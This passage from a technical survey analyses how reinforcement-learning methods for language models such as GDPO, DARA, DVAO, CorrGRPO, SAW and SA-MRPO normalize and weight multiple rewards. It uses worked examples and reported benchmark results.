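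*QueryAgent-R1* (2026), which trained a model to suggest search queries to online shoppers, also found that GDPO worked better than GRPO. The two methods performed similarly for the first 100 steps, but GDPO then reached a consistency score of about 0.12, roughly twice GRPO's.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four unsuccessful versions of per-reward normalization in a chapter on a search agent. Verma also calls his method GDPO, but it is his own "Group-Decomposed" variant. It also normalizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The rewards covered answer quality, use of evidence, cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions.

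The first version failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. None beat a single combined reward that credited good behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma blames a weaker signal from correctness and correlations between the rewards, which he thinks made their gradients contradict each other.

The weaker correctness signal is a more convincing explanation than conflict between the rewards. With equal weights and five uncorrelated rewards, correctness would supply only a fifth of the variance in the advantages. Only negatively correlated rewards, such as those for thorough searching and low cost, would conflict, since positively correlated ones would reinforce each other. But the book gives no scores for the first two versions, and the successful run also used a different reward, so the comparison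 doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

In Wang's milder failure, normalizing the prediction reward separately prevented the collapse on household tasks but left success rates below the baselines. Wang blames the division step in normalization, which still enlarges small differences within each group even if a cap limits the result. The size of the prediction reward's contribution doesn't explain the low success rates, because it was at most 0.077 in these runs, less than the 0.098 in a harmless run that only subtracted the mean.

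### The role of the batch step

GDPO's last step subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. The subtraction changes nothing, because the normalized rewards already sum to zero in every group. *MemCalib* (2026) omits the subtraction from its GDPO baseline and only divides by the root mean square, which gives the same result. Because the batch mean is zero, silent groups also keep advantages of zero, whereas subtracting the batch mean from raw rewards can give them nonzero advantages.

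The division scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so it can't change the balance between rewards or prompts within that batch. Its stated purpose is to stop the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. The sum of K uncorrelated rewards with weights of 1 has a standard deviation of √K if all are active, so without the division, nine rewards would give advantages three times as large as a single reward would.

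Dividing by the batch standard deviation also enlarges the advantages when few groups are active. If there is one reward, with a weight of 1, and it is active in 4% of groups, the batch standard deviation is √0.04 = 0.2 and the nonzero advantages become five times as large. If every attempt in the batch fails and only a dense reward with a weight of 0.1 varies, the batch standard deviation is 0.1, and dividing by it restores the dense reward to full size. GDPO therefore preserves the effect of the small weight only if other groups in the batch contain successes. Adam would cancel much of a constant change in scale, but this factor varies from batch to batch, and it also changes the strength of the rewards relative to any penalty for drifting from the original model.

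The experimental evidence on this step conflicts. Liu and colleagues report that some of their runs failed to converge without it. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, tested per-reward normalization with and without the batch step on mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Both rewards had equal weights:

| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B within limit | 8B accuracy | 8B within limit |
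|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Rewards added first, as in GRPO | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Per-reward, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |

Training with GDPO roughly halved the models' accuracy and made their compliance with the length limit almost perfect. Per-reward normalization can't be the whole cause, because GDPO without the batch step performed about as well as adding the rewards before normalizing. The models also met the limit more than 90% of the time before training, so there was little to gain from the length reward.

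The same paper's results on tool calling were nearly the opposite. Without the batch step, the 7B model's accuracy was 44.3%, below the untrained model's 47.8%, while GDPO reached 60.1% and adding the rewards first gave 58.4%. For the 3B model, the three methods were within 2.5 points. Jiang and colleagues report one trained checkpoint per method and don't investigate the collapse on mathematics. Zheng and colleagues trained three other models with the full GDPO method on a similar mathematics task, and none collapsed. The 13% result is therefore evidence that a GDPO run can fail badly, but weaker evidence that the batch step usually causes such failures.

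## Does normalizing each reward separately restore the intended weights?

Normalizing each reward separately stops a reward from dominating just because its scores are widely spread, but it does not restore the designer's weights in the rewards' original units. In those units, each weight becomes w_k/σ_k, where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k within a single group, so the rewards' relative weights change from group to group.

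*Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan safe trajectories, describes GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation, σ, as a hidden weight of 1/σ on that group. It warns that this weight can distort training when designers set priorities through the scales of rewards. But if the trainer adds the rewards before dividing, they are all divided by the same σ, so their relative weights stay fixed.

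### A group where the order reverses

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt. Seven are well formatted, and four are correct, including the badly formatted one. The correctness and format rewards are both pass/fail, with a weight of 1 each.

| Kind of response | Number | Raw total | Correctness, normalized | Format, normalized | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.38 |
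| Wrong, well formatted | 4 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −2.65 | −1.65 |

The designer's formula gives the same score to a correct but badly formatted response and a wrong but well-formatted one. Normalization divides each reward by its standard deviation, which is 0.5 for correctness and 0.331 for format. Being correct then adds 2.00 to a response's score, while being well formatted adds 3.02. This leaves the correct but badly formatted response with the lowest score in the group.

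Normalization can also reverse the ranking of responses. With a weight of 1.25 on correctness, the correct response has a raw total of 1.25 and the wrong ones have 1, but after normalization the correct response scores −1.40 and the wrong ones −0.87. The ranking reverses for any correctness weight between 1 and 1.51. In a group of sixteen with eight correct responses and one badly formatted response, the upper limit rises to 2.07.

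If one of eight responses is correct and four are well formatted, correctness is instead worth 1.51 times as much as format. After his four failed runs with separately normalized rewards, Verma warned that normalizing every reward destroys the priority of correctness. The example shows how that can happen, although normalization raises the relative weight of correctness in other groups.

Fixed scales, like those in *Quark Medical Alignment*, keep the trade-off between rewards constant. *MO-GRPO* tests fixed scales on translation, using means and standard deviations estimated once from 2021 data. The model did not exploit the readability reward with either fixed scales or group-wise normalization, and group-wise normalization did slightly better. *MO-GRPO* concludes that a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. However, fixed statistics can fit new text badly. Llama's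 readability scores averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media, so a fixed mean would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Where the coefficient goes

A coefficient has an effect only if the trainer applies it after normalization. Inside the reward it cancels, as it does for a lone reward under GRPO:

(w r − w μ) / (w σ) = (r − μ) / σ

Applied afterwards, it gives w (r − μ)/σ and keeps its full effect.

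In the competition problem example, response C had the best partial progress but a wrong answer. If the coefficient of 0.1 is applied after normalization, C's summed advantage is −0.44. If it is applied before normalization, progress counts as much as correctness and C's summed advantage is 0.76. Training would then make a wrong answer more likely, even though the designer wrote the same two coefficients.

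This mistake is easy to make when changing existing code. The *CorrGRPO* implementation receives rewards that already include their weights, which is harmless there because it adds the rewards before normalizing. For programming, the weights range from 0.05 for a valid format to 0.60 for passing every test. Normalizing the same inputs separately would give the format and all-tests rewards equal weight.

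Designers also express priorities through a reward's range. In the tool-calling experiments of *CorrGRPO*, the reward runs from −0.5 to 0.5 for function names, from −1 to 1 for parameter names and from −1.5 to 1.5 for parameter values. Normalizing each reward separately would also remove this 1:2:3 ratio, and the designer would have to restore it with explicit weights.

### A weighted sum of arcsines

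With one pass/fail reward and very large groups, GRPO climbs 2 arcsin √p, as Davis and Recht showed. Gradients add, so if p_k is the probability that a response to a given prompt earns reward k, per-reward normalization gives

Σ w_k ∇p_k / √(p_k(1 − p_k)) = ∇ Σ 2 w_k arcsin √p_k

The designer wants to maximize the average of Σ w_k p_k, but with each reward normalized separately, training follows the gradient of the average of Σ 2 w_k arcsin √p_k. This holds even if the rewards are correlated, because the expected gradient of a sum is the sum of the expected gradients.

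Each arcsine term rises from 0 to π w_k as the success rate goes from 0% to 100%, so each reward counts in proportion to its weight over the full range. But an improvement counts for more near either end. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and a success rate of 50%, while format has a weight of 0.3 and a success rate of 99%. A small increase in the format success rate then counts 1.5 times as much as an equal increase for correctness, although the designer wanted it to count 0.3 times as much.

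Davis and Recht argue that a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum regardless of the curve. With several rewards, this holds only if some response can earn all of them at once. If the rewards conflict, the curve can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy is correct on 60% of attempts and brief on 90%, and another is correct on 55% and brief on 94%. With equal weights, the first policy scores higher on the designer's sum, 1.50 to 1.49, but the second scores higher on the arcsine sum, 4.32 to 4.27.

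The effect is much weaker in small groups, as it is for a single reward. In the format example with groups of eight, a point of format counts on average about 0.4 times as much as a point of correctness, close to the intended 0.3. The ratio is far from 0.3 in groups where a response breaks the format, but those groups are rare.

### Advantage energy

Zheng and colleagues treat that rarity as an imbalance to correct. They start from a problem Liu and colleagues found with GDPO, that the model often concentrates on an objective much easier than the others, whatever the weights. Zheng and colleagues propose that the rewards differ in how many groups give them any signal.

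They measure this with advantage energy (a reward's summed squared advantages). In an active group,

Σ A² = Σ (r − μ)² / σ² = G − 1

because the sample variance σ² is the same sum of squares divided by G − 1. The result is the same for graded rewards as for pass/fail ones. If a batch has B groups and reward k is active in a fraction π_k of them, its energy is

E_k = B π_k (G − 1)

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives the same relation using the population standard deviation, showing that the average squared advantage over the batch equals the active fraction.

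If correctness is active in 80% of a batch of 500 groups of four, and format in 5%, their energies are 500 × 0.8 × 3 = 1,200 and 500 × 0.05 × 3 = 75. Normalization gives each reward the same energy per active group, but correctness still has sixteen times as much energy across the batch.

Zheng and colleagues call a reward sparse when few groups are active. By this definition, the reward for a format rule that the model almost always follows is sparse, even though it is usually non-zero.

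### DARA's correction

Multiplying a reward's advantages by α multiplies its energy by α². To match the energy of the most active reward, whose active fraction is π_ref, the multiplier must satisfy α² π_k = π_ref, so

α = √(π_ref / π_k)

In the example, the multiplier is √(0.80/0.05) = 4, which raises the format reward's energy from 75 to 1,200. Zheng and colleagues call the method Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA). It recomputes the multipliers for every batch and then applies GDPO's usual batch normalization.

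A reward active in very few groups would get a very large multiplier, so DARA caps the multiplier, at 5 in the mathematics experiments. If format were active in only 2% of groups, it would need a multiplier of 6.3. With the cap, its energy would be 750, or 63% of the energy of correctness. A reward with no active groups gets a multiplier of 1, which has no effect because all its advantages are zero.

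The symmetric variant multiplies both positive and negative advantages. The positive-only variant, which Zheng and colleagues use as their main method, leaves negative advantages the same size as in GDPO. They introduced it because a correct but overlong answer already gets a negative advantage for length, and the symmetric variant makes that penalty larger.

The two variants differ most when a reward is nearly saturated. Suppose fifteen of sixteen responses meet a length limit and the multiplier is 5:

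| | Each compliant response | Overlong response | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.25 | −3.75 | 15 |
| Symmetric | 1.25 | −18.75 | 375 |
| Positive-only | 1.25 | −3.75 | 37.5 |

The positive-only variant supplies a tenth of the symmetric variant's energy here, but would supply 94% of it if only one of the sixteen responses met the limit. It therefore gives nearly the full correction to rare successes and only a small part of it to rare failures, so its energies no longer match exactly. Its advantages also no longer sum to zero within a group, so the batch step subtracts a positive mean from every response's advantage, including in groups where no reward varied.

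Whether matching the energies restores the intended weights depends on what the designer meant by a weight. In the running example, the dense reward (partial progress) varies in every group, and the sparse reward (correctness) varies in 19% of them. With coefficients of 0.1 and 1 and per-reward normalization, the typical size of the dense reward's advantages over the batch is 0.23 times that of the sparse reward's. DARA's multiplier of 2.3 for correctness lowers this ratio to 0.1, which matches the coefficients. But in a group with no correct answer, the dense reward still determines every advantage.

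Judged by the designer's original formula, DARA's symmetric correction can make the weighting worse. In the earlier example with groups of eight, format had a weight of 0.3 and was satisfied 99% of the time. If every prompt has the same success rates, format is active in 8% of groups and correctness in 99%, so DARA multiplies format by 3.6. A point of format then counts 1.5 times as much as a point of correctness, as it does in very large groups, so the correction restores almost exactly the distortion that small groups had removed.

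The multiplier also widens the gap in the group with one badly formatted response. If format needed a multiplier of 2, the correct but badly formatted response would score −4.29, and the wrong but well-formatted ones would score −0.24.

### Equal noise is not equal signal

Zheng and colleagues justify using energy by linking it to the randomness of the gradient. Suppose the prompts and all the rewards in a batch are fixed, but the exact wording of the responses can vary. Each reward's contribution to the gradient then has an average, which is its signal, and random fluctuation around that average.

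The link requires a condition on the score, the gradient of a response's log-probability. Once the part common to all responses to a prompt is removed, the scores must fluctuate by about the same amount and almost independently of each other. (The common part has no effect, because the advantages sum to zero in each group.) A reward's contribution is then a weighted sum of independent noises, and its variance is

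c E_k / N²

where c is the variance of one response's score and N is the number of responses. Rewards with equal energy then add equal amounts of noise to the update.

If some responses have more variable scores than others, their squared advantages carry more weight, and plain energy is no longer the right measure. Score variability may well differ between long and short responses, since long ones contain more tokens. The condition is therefore least certain for a reward that separates responses by length, and that is the reward DARA amplifies in the mathematics experiments.

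Even where the condition holds, energy does not measure useful signal. The earlier example's judge, which gives random marks, would have the maximum energy, and DARA would scale up the other rewards to match it. A multiplier also scales a reward's signal and noise equally, so it cannot make that reward's own gradient more reliable.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a pass/fail reward, each active group still raises, on average, the probability of earning that reward on its prompt. The positive part of the advantages has the same effect. The proof does not cover the effect on other rewards, which lose influence. In the batch of 500, DARA gives the 25 groups with active format as much total energy as the 400 with active correctness. If the two rewards' advantages are uncorrelated, the batch step then shrinks the correctness advantages by 27% compared with GDPO.

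### How much faster the models learned

The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and staying within a 4,000-token limit. Without the correction, the length reward had 31–46% as much energy as the correctness reward at step 40, and this fell below 4% as the models began to meet the limit almost every time. The symmetric variant kept the two energies equal until the cap took effect, between steps 48 and 62, and then held their typical ratio at 0.39–0.49.

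The gain in speed appeared in this late phase. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GDPO and both DARA variants reached 80% compliance with the limit at step 20. They separated on the way to 99%:

| Model | GDPO | DARA, positive-only | DARA, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | step 111 | step 66 | step 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | step 142 | step 56 | step 50 |

For these steps, success meant that the ten-step average stayed above 99% for the next 20 steps. On separate test problems, the 7B model reached 95% compliance at step 50 with either DARA variant and at step 70 with GDPO.

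In tool calling, DARA mainly changed how soon the 1.5B model learned the format. The median format reward reached 0.8 at steps 14–15 with DARA, step 19 with GDPO and step 34 with GRPO. By step 100, DARA's lead had almost disappeared. The symmetric variant scored 51.2% for accuracy and 97.6% for format, compared with 50.4% and 97.1% for GDPO.

The theory predicts that, for a fixed number of responses, a reward should be active in a larger share of groups and supply more energy per response when the groups are larger. At a success rate of 5%, going from groups of four to groups of 32 multiplies the energy per response by 5.6, even though the batch then contains an eighth as many prompts. In the group-size test, the format reward was active in a larger share of groups when the groups were larger, and GDPO learned the format more reliably. The format reward also reached 0.8 sooner with every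 method, and DARA was the fastest at each size. These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of activity, because larger groups also give more accurate means and standard deviations.

A third reward, for reasoning in at most 16 words, was added to test whether a new objective reduces performance on an old one. GDPO's format score fell from 97.1% to 94.4%, while DARA's positive-only variant fell from 97.9% to 96.9% and its symmetric variant from 97.6% to 97.4%. Accuracy stayed between 50.4% and 50.7% for all three methods. The smaller drop in format score is DARA's clearest benefit in the final scores, though the three-reward runs used three random seeds rather than five.

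### What it cost in accuracy

The symmetric variant met the length limit most often and paid for it in correct answers. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks after 50 steps:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Too long | Correct and within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GDPO | 44.1% | 8.7% | 43.5% |
| | DARA, positive-only | 45.8% | 8.2% | 45.1% |
| | DARA, symmetric | 44.4% | 5.2% | 44.1% |
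| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GDPO | 60.8% | 7.6% | 59.2% |
| | DARA, positive-only | 60.3% | 4.4% | 59.7% |
| | DARA, symmetric | 58.8% | 1.7% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | GDPO | 57.5% | 6.8% | 56.5% |
| | DARA, positive-only | 58.3% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| | DARA, symmetric | 56.0% | 1.1% | 55.8% |

The symmetric variant was 1.4 to 2.4 points less accurate than the positive-only variant on every model. This is consistent with the difference in energy, since the symmetric variant penalizes the last few overlong answers much more heavily, including the correct ones. All the methods scored below the untrained models, which reached 48.9%, 68.2% and 64.7% but exceeded the length limit on a third to two-thirds of their answers.

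The positive-only variant looks like the better compromise, but its lead is small. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, plain GRPO had more answers that were correct and within the limit, at 60.5%. After 100 steps it was still slightly ahead, at 62.8% against 62.1%, while the symmetric variant had 60.5%. The runs shared one random seed, so differences of a point are weak evidence.

When DARA outperformed GDPO, it was giving extra weight to format or length. The experiments don't show how it would perform if correct answers were rare and a dense progress score varied in every group. In that case, the same rule would give extra weight to correctness, and it might raise accuracy instead of lowering it.

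Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a constant multiplier would do as well. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with the length reward's multiplier fixed at 5:

| Variant | Multiplier | Accuracy | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | Adaptive | 48.0% | 4.2% |
| | Fixed at 5 | 46.8% | 3.1% |
| Symmetric | Adaptive | 46.7% | 0.9% |
| | Fixed at 5 | 46.0% | 0.9% |

The adaptive multiplier preserved more accuracy in both variants. But the fixed multiplier of 5 is also DARA's upper limit, so the adaptive runs gave the length reward less weight for much of training. A fixed multiplier of 2 or 3 might have done equally well. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting the weight and how much from using a smaller one.

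## Can weights be adjusted to each reward's variance, saturation or correlation during training?

DARA sets its multipliers by how often each reward is active. A trainer can also compute the rewards' standard deviations, averages and correlations from the same responses, and four methods from 2026 use these statistics to make adjustments during training. DVAO and CorrGRPO keep the designer's weighted sum and change only its divisor, which changes the size of each group's step. SAW and SA-MRPO change the balance between the rewards.

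### DVAO: weighting by standard deviation

DVAO stands for Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization. Jiang and colleagues reason that a reward with a large variance carries a strong learning signal, while a reward with a small variance is mostly noise. DVAO therefore normalizes each reward within the group and gives it a weight proportional to w_k σ_k. But the σ_k in the weight cancels the σ_k in the normalization:

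A = Σ (w_k σ_k / Σ w_l σ_l) × (r_k − μ_k)/σ_k = Σ w_k (r_k − μ_k) / Σ w_l σ_l

GRPO and DVAO both subtract the group mean from the total weighted reward. GRPO divides the result by the standard deviation of that total, and DVAO divides it by the weighted sum of the individual rewards' standard deviations. Each divisor is constant within a group, so both methods rank the group's responses in the same order.

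DVAO's divisor is never smaller than GRPO's, and they are equal only if the rewards are perfectly correlated. If two rewards have equal weighted standard deviations, DVAO's advantages are 71% as large as GRPO's when the rewards are uncorrelated and 22% as large when their correlation is −0.9. DVAO therefore takes smaller steps on groups where the rewards conflict.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that a response's sensitivity to one reward depends on its scores on all of them, which they describe as regularization across objectives. GRPO has this property too. The derivative of its advantage A with respect to reward k is (w_k/σ_total) × (1 − 1/G − A²/G), which depends on the response's total reward.

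In their experiments, with equal weights and groups of sixteen, DVAO did better than adding the rewards first:

| Task and model | Accuracy, rewards added first | Accuracy, DVAO | Length or format, rewards added first | Length or format, DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Mathematics, 8B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Tool calling, 3B | 51.0% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 76.7% |
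| Tool calling, 7B | 58.4% | 63.0% | 76.4% | 79.2% |

Both methods have the same numerator, so the gains can't come from a better balance within groups. They must come from the relative size of the steps on different groups, the overall step size, or chance. Chance is possible because the table reports one trained model per method, but it is less likely because DVAO also did better in a sweep over five pairs of weights.

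### CorrGRPO: dividing by correlations

CorrGRPO also keeps GRPO's numerator, and divides it by the square root of the sum of all entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. For two rewards with a correlation of ρ, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ).

CorrGRPO counts every correlation equally in its divisor, whatever the scale of the rewards. The argument for this is that a reward with large values dominates GRPO's divisor. In the example in *CorrGRPO*, the third of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance of the total, so the 0.98 correlation between the other two hardly affects the size of the step. CorrGRPO removes scale only from the divisor, though, so a reward with values ten times as large still has ten times the influence within a group.

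If only one reward varies in a group, the divisor is 1. The advantage is then w(r − μ), as in Dr. GRPO, so the coefficient w keeps its full effect.

The divisor can also come close to zero when rewards conflict. Suppose two of four responses are correct but long and the other two are wrong but short, with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity. The correlation is −1, so the sum of the correlations is zero. The published code adds 0.000001 before taking the square root, so it divides by 0.001. Each correct response then has an advantage of 0.45/0.001 = 450, compared with 1 under GRPO. The numerator would be zero if the weights were equal, but designers who give conflicting rewards unequal weights should set a larger lower bound on the divisor.

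CorrGRPO raised average scores on four programming benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO, for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also improved tool calling by 1.8 to 2.7 points. In a third set of experiments, agents had to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool output. On the InjecAgent test, attacks succeeded 5.5–8.0% of the time after training with CorrGRPO and 8.8–13.9% with GRPO.

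It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the correlations. In the programming task, no reward has a weight above 0.6. Unless the rewards conflict, this limits the standard deviation of CorrGRPO's advantages to about 0.3, while GRPO's is 1. Smaller advantages weaken the rewards relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, which could explain why the policy's entropy fell more slowly in some runs. A comparison with GRPO without the division would help separate the two explanations, but *CorrGRPO* doesn't include one.

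Applying the same idea to GDPO's final batch step lowered the 7B model's average programming score from 48.9% to 48.2%. The batch divisor changes only the size of the advantages, so this drop roughly shows how much step size and chance alone can change these scores.

### SAW: weighting by relative spread

He, Bi and colleagues (2026) observe in *SAW* that models learn different rewards at different speeds. In their tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward began to rise quickly only after that. They regard the remaining variation in a nearly mastered reward as noise.

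In their example, per-reward normalization amplifies this noise enough to reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose four responses score close to 1 on a mastered reward, with one 0.05 above the average and another 0.05 below. Normalization turns these differences into 1.41 and −1.41. If only the lower-scoring response succeeds on a harder reward, its normalized rewards sum to 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32. The higher-scoring response gets 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83, despite failing on the harder reward.

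SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting) gives each reward a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean:

CV_k = σ_k / μ_k

A trainer can apply these weights to the raw rewards before GRPO normalizes the total, or to the separately normalized rewards in GDPO. He et al. prefer the coefficient of variation to the standard deviation because it doesn't depend on the reward's units. But units still matter in the GRPO version, because the weights multiply raw rewards. Multiplying a reward by 10 leaves its weight unchanged and makes its contribution to the total ten times as large.

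The coefficient of variation (CV) also depends on where the scale starts. A reward with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a CV of 0.4. Adding 1 to every score lowers the CV to 0.13 without changing the differences between responses. SAW subtracts the minimum possible score from rewards that can be zero or negative, but a learned reward model may have no known minimum.

SAW's reported gains are small. On tool calling, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for a 1.5B model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for a 3B model. It raised GDPO's from 33.8% to 34.0% and from 35.6% to 36.6%, respectively. On summaries of Reddit posts, which a language model scored out of 20, SAW added 0.6 points to GRPO's score and 0.3 to GDPO's. The same language model supplied the rewards during training, so this test can't show whether people would prefer the summaries. SAW's clearest advantage is that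 it added less than 3% to training time, while a competing method that compares the rewards' gradients added 159–189% and usually scored no better.

### SA-MRPO: weighting by distance from the maximum

SA-MRPO, the method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, uses the average reward directly. It computes a saturation s_k, which is 0 if the batch average is at the lowest possible reward and 1 if it is at the highest. After normalizing each reward within its group, it applies the weight

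w_k (1 − s_k)^γ

and then normalizes over the batch, as GDPO does. The exponent γ sets how strongly the method favours unfinished objectives, and γ = 0 gives GDPO.

Suppose a length reward averages 0.95 and a correctness reward averages 0.4. With equal coefficients and γ = 1, their weights are 0.05 and 0.6, so correctness counts 12 times as much as length. With γ = 0.75, it counts 6.4 times as much.

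The weights can turn a positive advantage into a negative one. Suppose a response is the only one of four within the length limit, which gives it a length advantage of 1.73, but it is also one of three wrong answers, which gives it a correctness advantage of −0.58. GDPO reinforces this response because the length advantage is three times as large. With the averages above, SA-MRPO starts to penalize it when γ exceeds

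ln 3 / ln 12 = 0.44

SAW and SA-MRPO are closely related, although their formulas look different. In the GRPO version of SAW, a reward's contribution to the spread of the total is proportional to CV_k σ_k = σ_k²/μ_k. For a pass/fail reward with the same success rate p on every prompt, this product is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p, which is the weight SA-MRPO uses with γ = 1.

### Three groups compared

The next table compares the methods on three groups of eight responses. The sparse reward is 1 for a correct answer and has a coefficient of 1. The dense reward is uncorrelated with correctness and has a coefficient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in every group. SAW and SA-MRPO also use batch averages, which are 0.05 for the sparse reward and 0.5 for the dense one. Each entry is the standard deviation of one reward's contribution to the advantages, before any batch normalization.

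| Method | Four correct: dense | Four correct: sparse | None correct: dense | One correct: dense | One correct: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| DVAO | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.014 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.23 |
| SAW with GRPO | 0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| Per-reward normalization | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
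| SAW with GDPO | 0.017 | 1.83 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 1.83 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

GRPO, DVAO and CorrGRPO have the same ratio of dense to sparse influence in any group where both rewards vary, but they differ when every answer is wrong. In that case, DVAO divides the dense reward by its own weighted standard deviation, so the coefficient of 0.1 cancels, as in GRPO. DVAO therefore does not protect against the collapse that Wang found in household tasks. SAW has the same weakness when combined with GRPO, even though it has already reduced the dense reward's weight.

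CorrGRPO keeps the coefficient in these groups, as do the three methods that apply it after normalizing each reward. But if every group in the batch fails, the final batch step removes this protection from SA-MRPO and SAW with GDPO, as it does from GDPO.

### Is a large variance signal or noise?

DVAO treats a reward's large variance as signal, while MO-GRPO and GDPO divide it out so that it doesn't give the reward undue influence. The delivery robot example showed that the right choice depends on whether the variance reflects real differences in value or only arbitrary units and noise.

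Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that DVAO may give more weight to a poorly designed reward whose variance is mostly noise. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* tests a case like this. While training Qwen2.5-3B on correctness and length, the researchers set the length reward to zero for a fixed share of responses, regardless of their actual length. With 10% of responses affected, no method's correctness changed by more than 0.4 points. With 30% affected, the losses were:

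| Method | Loss of correctness |
|---|---|
| DVAO | 10.2 points |
| GDPO | 5.9 points |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 2.7 points |
| SAW | 2.3 points |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 2.1 points |

Training had raised correctness by only 10 to 12 points, so DVAO lost almost the entire gain. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gap this large is probably not due to chance alone.

DVAO may have done worse than GDPO because of groups in which correctness doesn't vary. In a group where only the corrupted length reward varies, both methods give that reward a standard deviation of 1 before any batch step. In a group where both rewards vary equally and are uncorrelated, GDPO gives correctness a standard deviation of 1 and DVAO gives it 0.5. Relative to the noise from the length-only groups, correctness therefore has half as much influence under DVAO as under GDPO.

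SAW and SA-MRPO did better partly because the corrupted reward was the easier one to earn. If 70% of responses earn the length reward and 30% are correct, both SAW with GDPO and SA-MRPO with γ = 1 give length only 30% of the total weight. Both methods would handle an unreliable correctness checker less well. If a checker rejected 30% of the correct answers at random, the measured success rate would fall from 30% to 21% and the CV of correctness would rise from 1.5 to 1.9, so SAW would give the faulty reward more weight.

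### Should a nearly mastered reward fade?

The methods also differ in how they weight rewards that the model almost always or almost never earns. The next table gives the factor that each method applies to a normalized pass/fail reward, relative to the factor's value at a 50% success rate. It assumes that every prompt has the same success rate and leaves out the rescaling that makes the weights add up to a fixed total.

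| Success rate | DVAO | SAW with GDPO | SA-MRPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With groups of eight, DARA would give a reward 3.6 times as much weight at a success rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%. At 99%, this relative weight is about 180 times that of SA-MRPO.

Fading the weight of a nearly saturated reward makes sense when the last few failures are noise, or when removing them would do more harm than good. For example, some correct solutions need to exceed a length limit. Boosting the weight makes sense when the remaining failures are real and serious. If an agent leaks private data in 1% of its attempts, a designer would want to keep training it not to.

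The batch average can also hide failures that are concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose a model always follows a safety rule on 98% of prompts and breaks it half of the time on the other 2%. Its average is 99%, so SA-MRPO with γ = 1 multiplies the safety reward by 0.01 on every prompt, including the 2% where it separates good responses from bad ones. DVAO computes the standard deviation separately for each group, so it would keep the safety reward at full strength on those prompts.

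If a reward stays far from its maximum because the task is impossible, SA-MRPO keeps that reward's weight high throughout training. Some of the length rewards in the paper's experiments reach their maximum only for an empty response, so they can never be fully saturated.

A designer could avoid some of these problems by choosing a target score for each reward, such as 100% for safety and 90% for brevity. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a small judge model with four rewards, adjusts each weight according to the reward's distance from a target score, and reports better results than with fixed weights.

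### When rewards overlap

CorrGRPO changes the step size in response to correlations, but it leaves overlapping rewards in the sum. If a designer counts correctness twice alongside a brevity reward, correctness still has twice the weight. Olaleye and colleagues try to correct the sum with WAS-PO, which transforms the normalized rewards into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the originals, then applies the designer's weights to these components.

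Correcting the weights for correlation can make one of them negative. With two rewards weighted 1 and 0.3, this happens when their correlation exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the normalized rewards become 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalizes the second reward. This happened in a mathematics run where the two rewards were almost identical, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If the designer meant the weights to apply to the original rewards, no correction for correlation is needed.

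On tool calling with three rewards, WAS-PO had a higher average training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, by 3.8% on average. Its accuracy on separate test problems was slightly lower than GDPO's, so judging such methods by training reward alone can be misleading.

### Comparisons by other researchers

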